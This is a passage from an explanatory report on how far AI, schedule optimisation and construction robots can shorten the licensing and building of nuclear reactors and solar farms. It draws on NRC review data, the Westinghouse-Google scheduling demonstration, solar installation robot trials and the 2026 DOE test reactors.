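The planned time is the NRC's own forecast, so beating it doesn't necessarily mean a review was faster than earlier ones. The actual time covers the staff's safety review but not the commissioners' decision. The last column compares the resources the review used with the estimate, so it measures effort rather than speed.

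Kemmerer 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, has the largest time saving. However, Finan reports that the NRC shortened its schedule midway, from 27 months in May 2024 to 19 by July 2025, so the staff beat the final schedule by one month. TerraPower received its permit in March 2026, about 22 months after the NRC issued the first schedule.

Most of the time saved came from doing steps of the review at the same time. The original plan allowed nine months between the advanced and final safety evaluations, and the revised plan allowed four, because managers and the advisory committee would do their work while staff were finishing the evaluation. Kemmerer's review took 33% less time than first planned but used only 11% fewer resources, as one would expect if people did nearly the same work in a different order.

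AI is also unlikely to have been the main cause because the NRC adopted the 19-month plan before SimplifAI went into service. Some employees may have used other AI tools before then, and TerraPower may have used AI to answer questions faster, but the agency could rearrange its own schedule without AI.

The review of Hermes 2 used 43% fewer resources than expected because the NRC let reviewers reuse environmental information from the application for Hermes 1, which the same company had already licensed. Developers of standard designs hope for similar savings.

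### Deadlines and new rules

Over the same period, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to find faster ways to license reactors. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to revise its regulations wholesale and set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months, depending on the kind of application. The NRC immediately adopted matching milestone schedules but has left fixed deadlines for final decisions to future rules.

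A new licensing framework for advanced reactors took effect in April 2026, and in May the NRC proposed faster licensing for microreactors. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) reports that government and industry experts said the push was starting to produce results.

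Hearings got shorter too. Finan cites an Idaho National Laboratory estimate that the mandatory hearing used to delay a licence by about six months. The commissioners now hold it mostly in writing, and the one for Hermes 2 took ten weeks.

So much changed at once that nobody can tell how much time AI has saved. The reviews differed in design, in how well the applicants had prepared and in how much earlier work the staff could reuse. The deadlines applied whether or not reviewers used AI, while the loss of staff may have slowed some reviews. The NRC has also saved time without AI. Dave and colleagues cite earlier process improvements that cut schedules for changes at operating reactors by 40%.

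The agency could find out with a fairly simple experiment. It could choose half of the questions in a review at random, let staff use AI only on those, and record the hours spent on every question. Experts who didn't know where AI had been used could then grade the work. If AI saved many hours but the review finished no sooner, that would suggest the review was being held up elsewhere, perhaps by waiting for the applicant or the commissioners.

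### Design and simulation

AI could also save time while engineers are still deciding what to build. A change to the fuel or the cooling system affects temperatures and stresses elsewhere in the plant, and a detailed simulation of these effects can take days. An AI model trained on earlier simulations can estimate the result in seconds, so engineers can compare many more designs. They still need the detailed simulation for the final version, and physical tests to show that the simulation is accurate.

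Companies have published more announcements than measurements in this area. Microsoft and Nvidia say their tools will let engineers see immediately how a small change affects the whole design, but they give no figures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the start-up Atomic Canyon announced a plan to combine detailed reactor simulations with AI that automates parts of the licensing review, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025).

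The Argonne model gives a rough idea of how much time faster simulation could save in a review. The group allows 15 days of computing for each round of the hardest questions and assumes that language models can't shorten this time. If some other kind of AI made every simulation instant, the total in the model would fall from 15 months to about 13. The gain is small because the experts would still have to check all the answers.

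Better simulation could be more useful before the application is submitted. NuScale redesigned valves during its review. An applicant that has tested its valves in thousands of simulated accidents is less likely to do the same, or to start construction with an incomplete design, as happened at Vogtle. A better design could therefore save more time in construction than in licensing, although no one has yet shown this for a reactor designed with AI.

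### Environmental reviews and grid studies

Many gas, solar and wind projects also need environmental reviews. PermitAI, an Energy Department programme, turns decades of environmental documents into searchable data and helps officials find and summarise what they need, according to T&D World's *How AI Is Reshaping Grid Permitting and Why America Must Act Now*. Another government tool, SolarAPP+, automates permits for small solar systems. A policy memo from the Day One Project, summarised in Energy Central's *Enhancing US Power Grid by using AI to Accelerate Permitting*, proposes extending both to more states and towns. There is still little evidence that either tool shortens reviews of large plants.

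Reusing existing analysis may help as much as writing new documents faster. The NRC is preparing a general environmental study that reactor applicants could cite instead of repeating the analysis themselves. It expects the study to save up to 40% of staff effort, or roughly 6,000 hours, per application. AI could help decide which parts of such a study apply to a particular site. AI couldn't speed up fieldwork that depends on the season, such as a survey of nesting birds.

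The Day One memo claims that private software can simulate plants' connections to the grid in days instead of years. Even if that is right, faster simulation would shorten only the studies that come before a connection agreement, not the wait of nearly three years that Rand and colleagues found between agreement and operation.

### The safety objection

Critics argue that AI-written applications could make reactors less safe and might not even save time. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, argues that the purpose of licensing is not to produce documents. The people responsible for a reactor write a safety analysis partly to understand and control the risks. If software writes the analysis, the company may hold a licence for a plant that its own engineers don't understand well enough.

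Their other main concern is that checking a language model's work carefully could take longer than writing the document oneself. A model can produce a convincing page with a subtle mistake in it, and people tend to trust what a computer tells them, so reviewers have to check everything. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, and a NASA review that found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments. They also warn that attackers could tamper with a model or extract secret reactor data from it.

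Supporters reply that experts stay in charge. The Department of Energy says that in its approach, experts design, AI speeds up the work, and experts validate the results. Everstar's tool has to cite a source for its statements. The Argonne protocol would require a source for every binding entry and have a person write anything the AI couldn't support.

Some of the critics' evidence is out of date. They cite a test in which leading models from 2024 got fewer than half of a set of short factual questions right, and the study of programmers used tools from early 2025. Models in late 2026 are far more capable. The factual test was also designed to be hard, and licensing tools can look facts up in the applicant's documents.

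The Everstar test is more relevant, and its results partly support both sides. More than a year after the models that Guerra and Khlaaf criticised came out, the AI draft still mixed up a safety limit and an operating range, which is the sort of plausible error they predicted. A human reviewer caught the mistake, but we don't know what the reviewer missed, because the test had no answer key. To find out how much reviewers miss, the department could plant known errors in a draft and count how many its experts find.

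Checking this kind of document probably takes less time than writing it. At ten pages an hour, an expert would read 208 pages in about three working days. Tracing each number to its source would take longer, but probably still less than the four to six weeks a team takes to write the document. This may not hold for a new accident analysis, where the checker may have to repeat the calculation.

Even if AI models improve, engineers could still fail to understand an analysis they didn't do themselves. Converting a finished analysis from one agency's format to another's teaches an engineer very little, so a company loses little by giving that job to AI. Engineers learn more from working out how an unfamiliar reactor could fail, and they often need that knowledge later to write the operating procedures and respond when something goes wrong. An applicant could have its engineers build and defend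 the safety argument, and use AI to look for possible accidents they had missed. This would save less time than automatic drafting but might make the reactor safer.

AI drafting could also slow the regulator down. If an applicant can produce 3,000 pages in an afternoon, the NRC may receive more applications, and more careless ones, with fewer people to read them. The agency could use AI to reject incomplete applications early, but a polished application with a weak analysis would be harder to spot.

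### Delays that are not paperwork

About 5% of the documents in the Argonne sample faced obstacles outside the exchange of questions, such as data a supplier had not delivered or guidance the NRC had not written. This percentage may understate the delay, because one missing test can hold up a whole application. For example, a developer with a new type of fuel may have to leave samples in a test reactor for months or years and then examine them. AI can help design the experiment and reduce the number of samples, but it can't replace the measurements.

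Companies also delay their own projects for reasons that a language model would not have changed. Several applications between 2010 and 2020 took six to nine years, and Finan attributes much of that time to applicants who cut spending when the market for new reactors weakened.

Opponents can ask for a contested hearing if they show that the reactor affects them and raise a specific, supported dispute with the application. If they lose, they can go to court, where judges set the timetable. A county that refuses to rezone land, or residents who object to a solar farm or a power line, can stop a project even if it has every federal permit. AI might help a developer find a site that draws fewer objections or answer legal arguments faster. It would also help opponents search thousands of pages for a weak point at almost no cost.

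The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in 2026 that licensing won't be among the main impediments to new reactors, and that financing, supply chains, fuel and workers are bigger obstacles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC Chairman Nieh speaks at Energy Summit*. Nieh has an interest in saying so, but the Nuclear Scaling Initiative, a research group, also found that supply chains and the skilled workforce had not kept up with reactor technology. Construction also takes much longer than licensing review. Even if AI halved an 18-month review, it would save only nine months on a reactor that then takes five to ten years to build.

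## Trials of AI and robots on construction work

AI could save more time during construction than during regulatory review. But so far, companies have tested AI planning mostly in simulations and robots mostly on solar farms, where crews repeat one simple job hundreds of thousands of times.

### Making and revising a schedule

To schedule a plant's construction, planners divide the work into tasks that one crew can finish in hours or days. For each task they record the expected duration, the trade, the parts and tools, and the tasks that must come first. Software then calculates the earliest date for every task and finds the critical path. Building a new reactor involves hundreds of thousands of tasks, and planners spend months writing them from the design documents, as Westinghouse engineer Scott Sidener explained in Nuclear News' *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (2025).

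The schedule starts to go out of date on the first day. Planners update it from supervisors' progress reports, often once a week, but a crew that runs into trouble on Tuesday can't wait for the new version. If a valve doesn't arrive, the foreman sends the pipefitters to another job nearby, which keeps them busy but may not help the project. For example, they might be able to hang pipe supports in either of two rooms. Electricians are waiting to start in the first, and nobody needs the second for three weeks. If the foreman picks the second because it is closer, the electricians lose a day.

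An optimiser searches for a better order in which to do the work. It lists the tasks whose prerequisites are complete, removes those that lack parts, workers or space, and tries the rest in different orders. For each order, it can simulate the remaining work many times, with random late deliveries and absences, to estimate the average cost and finish date. It then varies the best order and tests the new versions in the same way.

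The results depend on the task list. Software can work out tasks and their order from a 3D model of the plant, which shows where every pipe, beam and duct goes. For example, it can work out that a pipe needs supports, two welds and a pressure test, and that a large duct has to go in before the pipe that would block its way. The model doesn't show whether a scaffold is missing or a crew is inexperienced, so supervisors still have to supply that information.

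### One room of an AP1000

On 18 November 2025, Westinghouse and Google Cloud showed journalists a tool of this kind, which they had developed in about six weeks. It generates the construction tasks from the AP1000's 3D model, and Google's optimisation engine, Vizier, helps put them in order. This is close to AI-directed human labour, except that a supervisor approves each change before the crews see it.

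Sidener demonstrated the tool on a room for air-handling equipment, which takes 345 tasks to build, including pipe fitting, steelwork and welding. The tool predicted that the work would take about 160 days and cost $3.8 million, allowing for simulated problems such as late supplies, sickness and a shortage of nuclear electricians.

Sidener then presented a day with 14 planned tasks, three of them delayed or on hold, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *A Google Cloud-Westinghouse Partnership is Using AI to Keep Nuclear Projects* (2025). Without the tool, the welders and electricians assigned to those three might come in and sit idle. The tool replaced the blocked tasks with the most valuable ones that crews could do that day, then recalculated the rest of the schedule. After ten rounds of optimisation, the estimated cost of the room had fallen to about $2.8 million. Sidener said a new schedule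 would take seconds or minutes instead of a week.

The saving is 26% of the estimated cost. Neither account gives the number of days the new schedule would save out of the 160. Both schedules were simulated, so the saving depends on the assumptions in the software about what crews would do without rescheduling. If three in every 14 tasks were blocked each day and their crews did nothing, perfect rescheduling would recover about 21% of working time. On a real site, a foreman would already have recovered some of that time by finding the crews other work.

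Saving time in one room may not get the whole plant finished sooner. It does so only if the room is on the critical path, and moving electricians into it may leave another room short of workers. A tool for the whole site would have to schedule hundreds of rooms that need the same crews, cranes and scaffolds, which is a much harder problem than the one in the demonstration. Software should also have its biggest advantage at that scale, because no foreman can keep track of a hundred thousand tasks.

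The Idaho formula that Forsyth and colleagues used gives a rough estimate of the months saved. If the tool cut labour hours by 26% across the whole plant, a well-run reactor project would take about 66 months to build instead of 72, and one with heavy rework and low productivity would take about 79 months instead of 89. That would be a useful gain, but the estimate assumes that a saving simulated in one room would hold everywhere.

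Better scheduling also can't shorten some steps. A welder on thick pipe has to let the metal cool between passes, and an inspector has to X-ray the finished joint. Fresh concrete needs days or weeks to gain strength before it can carry a heavy load. A scheduler can fill these waits, or the wait for a late pump, with other work. This gets harder towards the end of a project, when few tasks remain and most of them depend on each other. A missing pump can then delay the whole plant, even if the software reschedules everything else well.

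### Use since the demonstration

Early pilots of the platform have saved significant time and money, according to Google's *How Westinghouse is reenergizing nuclear power with — and for — AI*, which gives no figures. Neither Google nor Westinghouse seems to have published results from a working construction site.

Westinghouse has had few chances to try the tool on a new AP1000. The company aims to have ten under construction in the United States by 2030. POWER Magazine's *Westinghouse, Poland Begin Long-Lead Item Procurement for Country's First Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) reports that its Polish customer only recently hired it to start buying long-lead equipment for the country's first unit. The first evidence from a complete reactor project is therefore probably years away.

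Upgrades to existing reactors may provide evidence sooner. In October 2026 Google agreed to support work on 11 reactors owned by the American utility Constellation, which should add 890 megawatts before the end of 2032. In *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Corio (2026) says that Constellation is deploying Google's AI agents to plan these upgrades faster and streamline their construction. She reports no time savings yet.

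Much of this kind of work has to fit into refuelling shutdowns, which a reactor has every 18 to 24 months. Constellation has records of many earlier shutdowns planned without AI, so it could compare the hours, delays and rework with and without AI, which a company building its first reactor in decades can't do.

### The goal of halving reactor schedules

In February 2026, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) announced Prometheus, a more ambitious project with the chipmaker Nvidia. The two plan to use AI to help design, license, manufacture, build and operate reactors, "enabling at least 2x schedule acceleration".

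According to Idaho National Laboratory's web page *Prometheus*, the project aims to halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor by improving every stage, including construction. The laboratory has set no separate target for site work.

Halving the total time would be difficult without much faster construction. Suppose a large reactor takes four years to design and license and six years to build. Even if design and licensing were instant, construction would have to be a year shorter to meet the five-year target. If both stages took half as long, construction would take 36 months, while the shortest median for any country in the IAEA's records is 42 months. The goal may be more realistic for partners such as Oklo and X-energy, which are developing smaller reactors.

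In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy chose Prometheus as one of nearly 300 projects in its programme for AI in science (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). The award is $60 million over three years if Congress provides the money, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the department would negotiate with the winners before issuing any funds. Companies have committed more than $200 million, of which over $30 million is cash for research and much of the rest is computers, software and data. Westinghouse and the construction company Kiewit are among the partners.

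The team has built and validated a prototype and plans to launch a production version by March 2027. Its web page describes the technology as "super intelligence", the laboratory's name for ordinary AI. The planned tools for construction would sequence the work and help with inspection.

Prometheus has not reported any measured reduction in construction time. Idaho National Laboratory promises to record how long each process takes before introducing AI, and to publish these baselines along with its test methods. If it does, outsiders will be able to check any savings, which they can't do for the Westinghouse demonstration.

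### Progress tracking and productivity

AI can also help managers check what crews have built. Workers carry cameras through the site or fly drones over it, and software compares the images with the 3D model. It can then mark a pipe as installed, missing or in the wrong place. These checks also matter for scheduling, because an optimiser will send painters to an unfinished wall if its data list the wall as finished.

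The tracking could also reduce rework. At Vogtle, a camera system might have detected many of the badly spaced cables while electricians were still working in the room. It couldn't have detected the voids inside the concrete, and someone would still have had to act on the warnings.

Good field studies are scarce. Companies that sell AI planning or tracking tools publish stories about satisfied customers, but there seems to be no independent comparison of similar power plants built with and without such tools. Such a study would be hard to do well because designs, weather and workforces differ between sites, and managers who adopt new software early may also be better at running projects.

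Construction's record with earlier software gives some reason for caution about AI. Official American statistics show that output per construction worker has stagnated or fallen since about 1970, although builders adopted critical-path software, 3D design and tablets over the same period. Part of the decline may be measurement error, since statisticians struggle to adjust for changes in building quality. Even so, these tools clearly didn't raise productivity on building sites as much as automation did in factories.

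AI planning may turn out differently because the older programs mostly stored decisions people had made. A planner still had to notice a problem, think of a better sequence of work and persuade several foremen to follow it. An AI system can do the first two every few minutes.

### Robots that place solar panels

Trials of solar robots have gone further than trials of AI planning, because contractors have used the robots on real sites and counted the panels installed. In one of the most informative trials, the American start-up Luminous used its robots to install 5,000 panels at Goorambat East, a 250-megawatt solar farm in Victoria, Australia. These panels, about 1% of the total, formed a separate block so that the builders could compare it with blocks installed by hand.

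After a worker unboxes the panels, the robot uses cameras to locate one, picks it up and places it on a rail. One person then fastens it and another tightens the bolts. *Rise of the robots* (Hava, 2026) reports that the robot and its two workers installed about 450 panels a shift, compared with 600 to 700 for the usual crew of six. The robot crew was slower, but each of its workers installed about twice as many panels as a worker on the usual crew.

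Luminous reports a larger gain, with 3.3 times as many panels installed per person per hour towards the end of the trial. That figure probably reflects the robot's speed when it was running well, at 75 panels an hour, rather than its average over a shift. Luminous also sends a technician with each robot, and counting the technician as a third crew member reduces the gain per person over a full shift to between 1.3 and 1.5 times.

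The robot should get faster. Luminous is aiming for 130 panels an hour and sent out 27 software updates in one month of the trial, as engineers learned how slopes, dust and changing light interfered with the cameras. The crew lost two days moving pallets of panels because the planned layout didn't suit the robot. So far, installation by robot costs about as much per watt as installation by hand.

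Other companies report similar daily rates, but they compare them with very different estimates of manual work.

| Robot | People working with it | Panels per day | Manual rate given for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminous, at Goorambat East | 2, plus a technician | 450 | 600 to 700 for a crew of six |
| Leapting, at Culcairn | — | 480 at full speed; around 200 on average | 100 to 120 for a crew of four |
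| Rosendin, in Texas | 2 | 350 to 400 | — |
| Maximo, from AES | — | — | 250 to 300 for a crew of unstated size |

CleanTechnica's *Meet the robot replacing four workers at a time on solar projects* (2025) gives the rates for Rosendin and for Leapting at full speed, and The Robot Report gives the manual rate beside Maximo. The average for Leapting, a Chinese company, is calculated from pv magazine Australia's *Leapting robot completes install of 10,000 PV modules* (2025), which reports that the robot placed nearly 10,000 panels in just under ten weeks.

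Leapting claims that its robot is three to five times faster than manual work, but it has given conflicting figures for manual speed. The company has said that three or four workers need about 15 minutes to install a panel, or 32 panels in an eight-hour day. It has also said that a single worker installs 90 to 120 panels a day, according to pv magazine Australia's *Mounting install at Culcairn solar farm picks up pace using Leapting robots* (2025). The second figure is more believable because it matches the manual crews at Goorambat East, who each installed 100 to 117. On that basis, the robot at full speed replaces four or five workers, minus the people needed to assist it.

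Leapting also says the robot cut the project's timeline by 25%. This can't apply to the whole Culcairn farm, since contractors had put up more than 350,000 panels there by February 2025 and the robot installed 10,000, less than 3% as many. The company may have meant the part of the job that the robot worked on.

The biggest deployments are in the United States. Maximo, a robot developed by the utility AES, picks up, places and fastens solar panels. CleanTechnica's *More solar power 2x faster with Maximo robots* (2026) reports that it had installed about 10 megawatts by August 2024 and was due to reach 100 by the end of 2025. PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that it reached 100 megawatts in March 2026 at Bellefield, a one-gigawatt solar complex in California where four of the robots worked in parallel. AES claims in *Maximo* that the robot reduces panel installation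 time by up to 50% on selected parts of projects.

### Piles and assembly lines

Crews drive thousands of steel piles into the ground before they install solar panels. The American company Built Robotics makes machines that drive the piles autonomously. It estimated that one model could install 300 piles a day with two people, compared with 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023).

A different prototype from the company performed much worse at Goorambat East. Before the trial, Austrade's *Built Robotics receives million-dollar funding for Australian robotics project* gave a potential cut of about 82% in piling time. In Renew Economy's *Robots are coming!*, Bastien Sauvet, the contractor's project director, said the robots drove 120 piles a day, while crews using the usual method averaged more than 250. The robots installed 1,700 piles between February and mid-April 2025. At 120 a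 day, that would take about 14 working days, so they must have been idle or running slowly for much of the period.

Sauvet was more positive later in the year. In Renew Economy's *Future of solar*, he said that the piling robots and both kinds of panel robot had reached speeds comparable to manual teams once they were up and running. The piling robots may have improved before the trial ended, or he may have been speaking loosely. They were quieter than machines that hammer piles, because they vibrate them into the ground, so they might be allowed to work longer hours near houses.

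Terabase Energy, a Californian company, instead sets up a small factory on the site. Robots attach panels to the long steel tubes that will turn them towards the sun, and an inspection line checks for defects. Unmanned vehicles then carry the assemblies into the field, where workers lift them onto mounts. Terabase plans to automate this last step in 2027.

The company's new version, Terafab V2, finishes an assembly every two minutes. Terabase Energy (2026) says one line can install more than 20 megawatts a week if it runs around the clock. On a 50-hour week, the same line would install about 6 megawatts. Terabase's chief executive, Matt Campbell, told pv magazine (2026) that he wants to send four or five factories to one site and build a gigawatt in ten weeks. To do that, the factories would have to run almost perfectly, day and night, and Campbell says the equipment has to cope with badgers,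 tornadoes and hail.

The first version of Terafab had installed 40 megawatts across several projects. Matrix Renewables is now using Terafab V2 in a larger test, on part of a 457-megawatt solar farm in Texas, according to *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026). By March 2026, Maximo and the first Terafab had together installed about 140 megawatts, less than half a percent of what American solar developers added in 2024.

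### From faster panels to earlier power

Faster installation doesn't always make a plant open earlier. Engie, the owner of Goorambat East, said the robots had helped construction get ahead of schedule, according to PV Tech's *AI-powered robot installers exceed targets at Engie’s 250MW solar project in Australia* (2025). Commissioning began at the start of October 2025, but full power was still planned for mid-2026.

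Even where panel installation is on the critical path, it is only part of the work. In a hypothetical solar farm that takes a year to build, it might be on that path for four months. Halving that time would open the farm two months sooner, provided the piling crews stayed ahead and the electricians kept up. Two months is less than 4% of the 56 months that large American projects typically take from grid application to operation.

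The robots may be more useful where workers are hard to find. Many of Australia's panel installers are backpackers, and contractors struggle to keep them at remote sites for six months. At the Goorambat rates, six people with three robots could install about 1,350 panels a shift, twice as many as they install by hand, so a contractor who can hire only half the usual crew could still finish on time. An AI company that wants several gigawatts of solar power at once could benefit more from needing fewer workers than from a faster robot.

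Solar crews still unbox panels, move pallets, tighten bolts and connect cables. Luminous hopes to automate moving the pallets, and it is working with manufacturers on fasteners that are easier for robots to use than nuts and bolts, such as push-in pins. A solar farm designed for robots might be much faster to build than one of today's designs with robots added.

### Why reactors are harder to automate

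A solar robot repeats one movement in the open air. Luminous could correct its software 27 times in a month because its robot did the same job thousands of times. Work inside a reactor is more varied. The AP1000 room in Westinghouse's demonstration needs 345 tasks from several trades, and many of the plant's other rooms have different layouts, so a robot fitting pipes there might do a particular job only once or twice before the crew moved on.

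Crowded workspaces are also a problem for robots. At Goorambat East, the panel robot worked between two rows while people stood on the far side of the racking, and the piling robots shut down if anyone came too close. In a reactor room, welders, electricians and scaffolders may be working within a few metres of each other. A robot with the same safety rule would keep stopping there, unless managers cleared the room and held up everyone else.

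Construction mistakes are more serious in a nuclear plant than on a solar farm. A crew can replace a cracked solar panel in minutes, but a bad weld in a reactor's cooling system may stay hidden until a pressure test and then take weeks to repair. Builders therefore have to prove that a welding method works before they use it on safety equipment, and keep records for each joint. If a robot learned a better technique, builders would have to prove that it works before the robot could use it on this equipment.

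Some automation already works in nuclear construction. Welding machines that travel around a pipe on a track have existed for decades and produce very consistent joints. However, people still have to align the pipe ends, attach the machine, watch the weld and inspect the result, and there has to be room for the track. The welding itself may take only a small part of the hours a crew spends on a joint.

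Robots are more likely to save time in the workshops that make steel modules and cages of reinforcing bars than on the construction site. In a workshop, engineers can bring the work to the machine, keep people out of its way and make the same part for several reactors. Moving work there would reduce the labour needed at the site, but it would shorten construction only if the modules arrived complete and on time.

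## Projects that were built unusually fast

Nobody has yet used AI to run the construction of a whole power plant, so the trials can't show how quickly one could be built. A few projects finished far sooner than usual and give some idea of what is possible. They include four tiny test reactors, a yard of portable gas turbines, a battery, a solar farm, two large Japanese reactors and a wartime plutonium reactor. AI seems to have played little part in any of them.

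### Four test reactors by the Fourth of July

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of getting all three to criticality by 4 July 2026. Criticality is the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The department accepted 11 projects from 10 companies into its Reactor Pilot Program and later opened a second programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

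Four start-ups met the date, although it had looked unrealistic. Research reactors typically take at least two years to build once construction starts, according to Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office until 2024 (NPR, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, 2026). The dates and power levels in the table come from *Reactor Pilot Program Update* (Garrish, 2026), a set of slides by the department's head of nuclear energy.

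| Reactor | Site | Preliminary safety approval | Criticality | Heat produced | Next planned step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | Existing building, Idaho National Laboratory | January 2026 | 4 June | Under 100 watts | Reactor producing about 270 kilowatts of electricity, 2027 |
| Valar Ward 250 | New site in Utah | February 2026 | 18 June | Zero power at first, 100 kilowatts two weeks later | More tests at higher power, 2026–27 |
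| Deployable Energy Unity | Existing shielded room, Idaho National Laboratory | 22 May 2026 | 30 June | Under 1 watt | Full power by July 2027 |
| Aalo Critical Test Reactor | New building, Idaho National Laboratory | 3 March 2026 | 4 July | Under 10 watts | Reactor producing about 10 megawatts of electricity, 2027 |

Valar broke ground in September 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it built the reactor's parts in California while crews prepared the Utah site. In February, three Air Force transport planes flew the parts there. "Nine months ago, this was an empty site," its founder, Isaiah Taylor, said in June, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026). The nine months don't include Valar's earlier work with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test the physics in a separate core, which Valar says took two years.

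Deployable had the shortest schedule, going from kickoff to a reactor ready for criticality in roughly 150 days on a "single-digit million" dollar investment, according to POWER Magazine's *Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026). The company had dropped an earlier design because the fuel and materials were expensive and hard to get, and switched to ordinary low-enriched uranium. The reactor's core was small enough to "fit through the doorway" of a room that already had thick shielding and a deep pit. More than 100 Idaho National Laboratory staff supported the work.

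Aalo put up its own building, so its case is more relevant to construction, but sources differ on how long the work took. According to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026), the company broke ground two weeks after its selection in August 2025, about ten months before the reactor achieved a chain reaction. Aalo (2026) gives less than eight months for the same period, so it must be counting from a later date. Chief executive Matt Loszak has said that crews built the reactor in 36 days after site work began, then fitted it with modules from the company's factory in Texas. In *Aalo Atomics Unveils Critical Test Reactor* (Loszak, 2026), he describes the team working around the clock.

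The companies don't mention AI when they explain their speed. Deployable's chief executive, Bobby Gallagher, credited a design that uses existing materials, available suppliers and an experienced team. Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, credited frequent prototypes and doing most of the work in-house (*Aalo's 2026 Plan*, 2026). Aalo does use Microsoft's AI software to draft permit documents, which may have saved it some time.

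### Why zero power is quick

All four companies first reached zero-power criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction too weak to produce useful heat or electricity. Aalo's core produced less heat than a small light bulb. The power reactor the company plans to build next should produce 30 megawatts of heat, at least three million times as much.

A core that makes a few watts needs no cooling system, so Aalo ran its test without the liquid sodium that will cool the later reactor. The fuel also stays only slightly radioactive, which lets engineers adjust the core by hand between experiments. Arafat writes that, for these reasons, such a facility "can be built and licensed extremely fast."

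A working power station needs pumps, heat exchangers, a turbine, and a way to remove the heat that used fuel gives off after shutdown. Its materials have to survive years of heat and radiation. The start-ups achieved a first chain reaction with most of the power plant still to build. At Vogtle, operators reached that point after crews had built nearly everything else, and both units still needed months of testing.

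Supporters of the programme accept this. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the energy policy group ClearPath, point out that physicists first achieved zero-power criticality in 1942 with a pile of bricks, and that this milestone is many steps from reliable commercial power. They think the value is in the data and the experience of running a project. That seems right, particularly for a company that has never handled nuclear fuel.

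### Which reactor Aalo started

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Aalo-X had gone critical. Aalo-X is Aalo's planned 10-megawatt power plant, with sodium, a steam generator and a turbine. Anyone who took the announcement literally would therefore think Aalo had built a power plant in under a year.

The reactor that went critical was the Critical Test Reactor, which has a full-scale core and is separate from the planned Aalo-X. Aalo's announcement names it and says that work has begun on a second reactor, due to produce electricity in 2027. Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026) also describes the test reactor as a zero-power version of Aalo-X.

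Aalo caused some of the confusion. In a February post, Arafat promised that Aalo-X would reach criticality by Independence Day, but later in the same post he dated its first criticality to early 2027. Nuclear Engineering International's *Aalo unveils Critical Test Reactor* treated the test reactor as the facility housing Aalo-X.

### Approval without the usual licence

American power reactors normally need an NRC licence. The four start-ups instead relied on the Department of Energy's authority over research reactors. Under the executive order *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register), that authority covers advanced reactors that the department sufficiently controls and that don't produce commercial power.

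The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) describes four stages. First, the company and the department agree on how the company will design for safety. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half complete, and a final one when the design is finished. Officials have 45 days to review each document after accepting it. Lastly, they check that the finished reactor is ready to start.

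A company can begin building at the earliest point the law allows, but it can't load a significant amount of nuclear fuel until the last stage. Construction and review therefore overlap, and the company may have to rebuild something if reviewers object. Deployable received its final safety approval 20 days after the preliminary one, and Aalo received its final approval after 58 days. The NRC's fastest recent review of a construction permit took ten months, though for a far more powerful reactor.

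The department also rewrote its rules. It reduced the steps before construction from 17 to 11 and removed more than 900 of its 1,500-plus pages of guidance, according to the Department of Energy's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026). NPR found that officials had shared the new safety and security orders with the companies before publishing them. The orders no longer required operators to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, or to put a named engineer in charge of each critical safety system. About 30 department experts and a dozen borrowed from the NRC reviewed the designs. Companies could ask to skip the usual environmental assessment, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026).

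In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, Lyman (2026) calls this a massive experiment in deregulating untested reactors. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, told NPR that the cuts might not even simplify reviews, because detailed rules had shown companies how to comply. In *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work*, the Breakthrough Institute worried that a political deadline would press officials to approve a design before it was ready.

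It's hard to tell how much time the looser rules saved. A reactor that produces a few watts can't release much radioactivity, so even a strict review could be short. The same rules would be much riskier for a reactor that runs at full power for years.

### The four companies since July

Valar has gone furthest. On 1 July it used electricity from its reactor to run an Nvidia desktop computer. Deseret News (2026) gives the output as 100 kilowatts of electricity, but Garrish's slides give 100 kilowatts of heat. The heat figure is more believable. The slides list the reactor's capacity as about 250 kilowatts of heat, and Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage* reports that it was running at 37% of full power, which would be about 93 kilowatts. Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026) puts the electrical output at around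 10 kilowatts.

Valar's commercial reactor is supposed to produce 5 megawatts, 500 times as much as the demonstration. It will need a turbine or steam generator in place of the demonstration's simple thermoelectric device. The company has since raised $1 billion, but it had not publicly applied for a commercial licence when it announced the funding.

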